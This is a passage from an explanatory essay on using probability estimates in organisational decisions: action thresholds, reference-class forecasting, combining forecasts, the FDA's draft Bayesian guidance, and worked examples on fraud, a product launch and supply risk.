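All four groups should see the same base rate, or group C might win only because it had better information. Comparing A with B would measure the benefit of listing and rating the evidence, which the CIA's analysts valued. Comparing B with C would isolate the effect of the calculation, and comparing C with D would show whether Bayes' rule does better than a simpler formula. Edwards made a comparison similar to A with C in his laboratory experiment, but his imaginary wars had no correct answers.

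To test the fourth step, the company would show the probability to the manager who decides on payment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. If managers make the same choices with the probability as without it, it is useless to the company, however accurate it is. If their choices differ, the company can compare the total cost of checks and undetected fraud between the two halves. To estimate the undetected fraud, it would also have to investigate a random sample of the invoices that managers decided to pay.

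Such a trial should measure accuracy as well as money. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, a rule of thumb is that each group needs

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

participants. In the tournament's fourth year, trained and untrained forecasters differed by 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, which calls for about 180 people in each group. Detecting a difference of EUR 7,000 among firms whose revenues vary as much as those in the founders' trials would take about 2,250 firms in each group, roughly six times as many as Camuffo and colleagues had. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals would increase these numbers, because colleagues tend to work alike, but it would stop clerks from copying one another's methods.

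## Choosing a method for a given question

Until someone runs such a trial, organisations have to choose between methods without knowing exactly how much each one helps. They can save some work by first asking whether a more accurate probability estimate could change what they do.

### The action threshold

A firm suspects a supplier of fraud and is deciding whether to block it. Let p be the probability that the supplier is fraudulent. Compared with doing nothing, blocking gains the firm an amount B if the supplier is fraudulent and loses it an amount C if the supplier is honest. On average, blocking gains

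p × B − (1 − p) × C

The firm should block the supplier if this is above zero, which happens when

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. If blocking an honest supplier costs $5,000 and blocking a fraudulent one saves $20,000, the threshold is 5,000/25,000, or 20%. A clerk who judges the probability of fraud to be 80% will block the supplier, but would not after calculating it to be 9%.

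Suppose the firm could also order an audit that costs $500 and always detects fraud before any money leaves. Auditing an honest supplier loses $500 and auditing a fraudulent one gains $19,500, so an audit is better than doing nothing when the probability of fraud is above 2.5%. Blocking the supplier without an audit is better only above 90%, where the expected loss from blocking an honest supplier falls below $500. The clerks' estimates of 9% and 80% both lie between these thresholds, so both clerks should order the audit, and the error doesn't change the decision.

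Doctors use the same pair of limits. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, they can rule out a disease if its probability is below the test threshold, treat it without testing if the probability is above the treatment threshold, and investigate if it is in between. The treatment threshold varies greatly with what is at stake. For example, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

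The threshold also depends on values. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, let patients weigh the harms of a treatment more or less heavily than its benefits. A firm that thinks wronging an honest supplier is twice as bad as a $5,000 loss should set C at $10,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. Two directors may therefore agree that the probability is 25% but disagree about whether to block the supplier.

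Before collecting more evidence, the firm can work out how strong it would have to be to change the decision. Moving the odds of fraud from 9:89 to 1:4, the 20% threshold, takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If the only available evidence is a reference from another customer, and nobody thinks a bad reference is more than twice as likely for a fraudulent supplier as for an honest one, asking for it cannot change the choice by itself.

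### What to ask next

If a better probability could change the choice, these questions help to decide how to get one:

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the decision still open? | Skip the forecast and watch for signs that the decision is going wrong |
| Can people list the main outcomes? | Compare the options across several scenarios |
| Is there a reference class with known outcomes? | Ask several people for independent forecasts |
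| Can people judge likelihood ratios and allow for shared sources? | Keep to the base rate or to averaged forecasts |
| Will the organisation learn what happened? | Use a range, and score related short-term forecasts |
| Do people without a stake control the inputs? | Change who supplies them |

The order matters because an early "no" can make the later work unnecessary. There is no point in searching for a reference class if the board has already signed the contract. To find out whether a decision is still open, someone can ask the decision-maker to write down, before seeing any forecast, a probability that would change their mind. If the decision-maker cannot name one, there is no need for an analyst. Schweitzer's conditions for the CIA's reports, such as mutually exclusive answers and a rich flow of information, cover only whether the method will work, not whether anyone would act on the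 result.

### Calculating from records

When an organisation handles many similar cases, software can do the updating. It stores the base rate and a likelihood ratio for each warning sign, multiplies them for each new case and compares the result with the threshold. When an investigation ends, staff enter the outcome and the software revises its counts. Schweitzer describes a classic example from 1963, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace investigated whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve disputed *Federalist* papers. They counted how often each man used words such as "upon" and "whilst" in his known writings and, using Bayes' rule, attributed all twelve papers to Madison.

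This method can fail with small samples. If 3 of 10 fraudulent suppliers showed a warning sign and none of 40 honest ones did, the likelihood ratio is infinite, so the software will treat any supplier with the sign as certainly fraudulent, whatever the other evidence. Schweitzer recommends replacing a zero with a very small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. Replacing it with 0.1% gives a ratio of 300. Adding one imaginary supplier with the sign and one without it to each group gives 4/12 and 1/42, a ratio of 14. The lower ratio is more sensible for a sample of 50.

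If there are only a few signs and the base rate is steady, a frequency table of past cases serves the same purpose as formal Bayesian updating and requires no multiplication.

### Reference-class forecasting

A new railway is not one of a thousand identical cases, but other people have built railways. *Reference-class forecasting* uses their results in three steps, which Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes:

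1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find out how the outcomes of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, was asked to recall similar teams. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert's memory held a usable reference class, but the team carried on despite knowing the base rate. They finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

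Britain made the method a requirement. In August 2004 its transport ministry published "uplifts", percentages that local authorities had to add to their cost estimates when they applied for money. The uplifts came from the record of completed projects, including 172 roads:

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
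| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

Reviewers first used the uplifts that October, on a plan for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, about 25%, for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup, working for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts and found that the budget would need to be £357 million for an even chance of not being exceeded, and £400 million for an 80% chance. By that standard, the promoters' total of about £320 million would more likely than not be too little. Arup noted that the true risk was probably higher, because the uplifts were meant for projects with a finished business case, which this plan did not yet have.

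Choosing between a 50% and an 80% chance that the budget will be enough also means setting a threshold. If each pound of overspending does four times as much harm as a pound reserved unnecessarily, the best budget has a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% figure only for investors who accept a high risk or who have many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others.

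A five-step version in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also uses the planner's own estimate. After studying the reference class, the planner makes an intuitive forecast, assesses how reliable such forecasts are, and moves it towards the class average. Say that similar projects overran by 40% on average, this planner expects 10%, and planners' forecasts have had a correlation of 0.3 with results. If forecasts and results vary by about the same amount, the corrected forecast is

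40% + 0.3 × (10% − 40%) = 31%

This resembles Bayesian updating, with the reference class as the prior and the planner's opinion as rather weak evidence.

Somebody still has to choose the class and supply the base cost, so Flyvbjerg goes too far when he argues that the method bypasses human bias because nobody has to imagine what might go wrong. He acknowledges that cities competing for national funds have no reason to correct their own forecasts, and that builders may spend a large reserve because it is there. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that governments and companies in at least six countries have used the method, but Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) reports that it has not caught on in the United States. Its popularity does not prove that it is accurate, and *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a large signalling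 project for which it was inaccurate.

### Combining several people's judgements

For a question that develops over weeks, a small group can record its odds and update them as news constantly arrives. Its members can follow the CIA's procedure, but judge likelihood ratios without seeing the running odds, as Edwards recommended.

Schweitzer reports that his analysts submitted surprisingly different items, which is a good reason for such groups to ask several people. If two items overlapped, an analyst rated only one. Because people tend to report events and not their absence, the coordinator sometimes added an item on how likely it was that *only* these events would occur if a given hypothesis were true. Including that item means that a quiet month can lower the estimated probability of war.

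If nobody can judge likelihood ratios, the group can forecast the outcome directly. The members write down their probabilities before they talk, exchange reasons, and revise their figures privately, and the coordinator averages the results. This is close to the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s and the CIA adapted for its Bayesian reports. Schweitzer describes a study in which Frank Klingberg asked 220 people in 1937 to rate the chance of war within ten years for 88 pairs of states. The ratings correlated highly with the sides that states took in the Second World War and the order in which they joined. The correlation measures only how well people ranked the dangers, and a group can rank them well while making every probability too high.

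If forecasts differ too widely to settle the choice, or nobody can list the outcomes well enough to forecast them, the organisation can look for a *robust* option, one that does tolerably well in every plausible future. People describe a few of these futures and estimate how each option would perform in each one. They can then prefer the option that never falls far behind the best one for that future. This still involves judgements about probability, because people have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

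### Rules fixed in advance

People can use any of these methods to justify a decision already made. Drug regulators face the same problem, because the company that wants to sell a drug also supplies the evidence for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices by 2021, when Lizzie, a researcher writing on a statistics blog, passed on a mistaken remark that a former colleague had heard at a meeting: "No regulatory body uses Bayesian statistics to make decisions." In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, with support from a trial whose main analysis used Bayes' rule to include data from an earlier trial.

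FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out what the agency expects from Bayesian analyses. The agency invited comments by 13 March, before work on the final version (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance was still a draft on 5 June, when Clinical Leader published *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and it would not be binding even in its final form.

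Under the draft, a company should state before the trial what will count as success. The rule usually has the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft allows companies to choose these numbers by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against that of rejecting a good one, which makes c an action threshold. Requiring 98%, for example, amounts to treating the loss from approving a useless drug as 49 times the gain from approving a good one.

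The company should also fix the prior in advance and explain which earlier studies it used and which it left out. The draft asks specifically for evidence that suggests scepticism. An example shows why the timing matters. In a trial with adults, a drug improves a symptom score by 4 points, with a standard error of 1. In a small trial with children, it improves the score by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The company may use the adult result as its prior for children, but should discount it because children may respond differently. One way is to multiply the weight of the adult data by a factor between 0 and 1:

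| Weight given to adult data | Estimated effect in children | Probability that the drug helps children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 86% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 69% |

If success requires 97.5%, the drug passes with a weight of 0.5 and fails with a weight of 0.25. Both weights are defensible, so a company that could choose after seeing the children's results would choose 0.5. Under the draft, companies should also report the results under other reasonable priors, so reviewers can see how much the outcome depends on the weight.

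A firm can borrow these rules for its own decisions. Before anyone calculates a probability, the firm can record the prior and its source, what would justify changing it, the kinds of evidence that will count, and the threshold for acting. People with no stake in the decision can then supply the inputs. The purchasing manager may know most about a supplier, but an auditor can turn that knowledge into ratings, ideally from a description that omits the supplier's name. The draft similarly suggests that companies may do well to settle how they will use earlier trials before seeing those trials' results.

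Once the outcomes are known, someone should score the forecasts and compare them with the score from always forecasting the base rate. Analysts who do no better than the base rate have not improved on the records. Expecting this comparison also gives analysts a reason to be honest, if their careers depend more on the score than on pleasing whoever commissioned the forecast.

These safeguards are weaker inside a firm than at the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug. They also take time. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that trade groups complained that documentation demands could put companies off Bayesian methods altogether. The trade groups have an interest in lighter rules, but such demands could put ordinary businesses off too. Writing a protocol makes sense for a merger or for a rule that will handle thousands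 of invoices, but for a single $5,000 choice it would cost more than it could save.

### A fraud alert

The screen has flagged an invoice, and records show that 9 of the last 98 flagged invoices were fraudulent. With the earlier costs of blocking and auditing a supplier, and treating a fraudulent invoice as proof of a fraudulent supplier, the average gains compared with doing nothing are:

| Probability of fraud | Audit | Block |
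|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,300 | −$2,750 |
| 50% | $9,500 | $7,500 |
| 95% | $18,500 | $18,750 |

The decision is open until the firm pays. There are two main outcomes, the reference class is good, and audits will show which outcome occurred. The frequency table is enough here because it shows that the firm should audit. If the supplier has also changed its bank details, the probability rises to about 50%, and the firm should still audit.

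The calculation becomes useful when there is no time for an audit. If payment is due today, the firm must either pay or block the supplier, and the threshold for blocking is 20%. At that threshold, the firm pays if the invoice has only been flagged, and blocks the supplier if the bank details are also new. Software can apply this rule to every invoice, as long as the two signs are separate evidence. The audit department, not purchasing, should maintain the likelihood ratios, and it should occasionally audit invoices without a flag to find out what the screen misses.

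### A product launch

The toaster company's blender would cost $3 million to launch and bring in $10 million if it succeeded, so the threshold is 30%. The manager's earlier range of 35% to 68% came from priors that nobody could check. If her finance department found 24 comparable launches of kitchen appliances, of which six succeeded, the base rate would be 25%. That is just below the threshold, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 45%.

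She may want to raise the 25% because the prototype works and focus groups liked it. But if the other 24 products also had working prototypes and happy focus groups, the base rate already includes those advantages, and raising it would count them twice. Only evidence that distinguishes the blender from those products should change the figure. Similarly, Flyvbjerg lets project managers use a smaller uplift only if they can show that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

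A large retailer's advance order might be such evidence. If her colleagues judge its likelihood ratio to be between 1.2 and 3, the probability of success is between 29% and 50%. The threshold lies just inside that range, so the update does not settle whether to launch. A regional trial may be a better use of their time than arguing about the ratio. If the trial costs $300,000 and is right 80% of the time, running it first and launching only after a good result is the best plan for any probability between about 15% and 55%. That covers all of her colleagues' estimates, so they can support the trial without agreeing on a probability.

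The reference class may also change the threshold. If similar launches cost 30% more than planned, the company should expect to spend $3.9 million, and the threshold rises to 39%. The regional trial is still the best plan between about 19% and 65%. Since the manager wants to launch the blender, somebody else should choose the 24 comparison products. The company will get only one result to learn from, but it can score her team's forecasts of production costs and first-quarter orders much sooner.

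### A war that could stop supplies

A manufacturer buys a vital part from a country whose neighbour may attack it. The company can pay $2 million a year to keep a second supplier ready elsewhere. If supplies stopped for a year, the company would lose $40 million, and the second supplier would prevent 60% of that loss.

The company needs the probability that supplies will stop, which is not the same as the probability of war. If the chance of war is 16% and half of such wars would stop supplies, the chance of an interruption is 8%. But if the forecasters had already defined "war" as a conflict that stops supplies, halving their figure would count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the very events that a treatment should prevent. For such cases they derive a threshold for the risk of the event itself,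 which is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. The same reasoning gives the manufacturer a threshold of

2 / (0.6 × 40) ≈ 8.3%

The company has no close reference class, since wars between these two countries are rare and other pairs of countries differ in important ways. A weekly odds update would suit a question about the next month, but the company needs several months to prepare a supplier. It therefore asks five people for independent forecasts of a year-long interruption, and they answer 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%. The simple average is 9.2%, above the threshold. The geometric mean of their odds gives 7.7%, below it. The choice therefore depends on how the company averages the five forecasts, which makes it too close to settle this way.

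The company then widens the comparison to include a three-month interruption, which would lose it $10 million, and a reserve of parts, which would cost $1 million and cover the first three months of any interruption. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars. The average costs assume a 5% chance of a three-month interruption and either a 3% or a 20% chance of a year-long one:

| Option | No interruption | Three months | One year | Average cost at 3% | Average cost at 20% | Most it can exceed the cheapest option |
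|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 40 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Reserve of parts | 1 | 1 | 31 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Second supplier | 2 | 6 | 18 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

The second supplier is the robust choice because, on average, it costs at most about $1 million more than the cheapest option anywhere between 3% and 20%. This holds if the top of the range is raised to 40%, but if it is lowered to 10%, the reserve of parts becomes the safest choice. The company should therefore ask the person who said 20% for their reasons, and check that they do not work for the department that wants the new contract.

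A second supplier that does not depend on the same ports or raw materials would also help after a factory fire, a bankruptcy or something that nobody has listed. The table does not include this benefit. If supplies continue all year, the company will learn little about whether 3% or 20% was right, so it should keep the five forecasts and score the same people on questions that will be settled sooner, such as whether shipping insurers will raise their rates by June.
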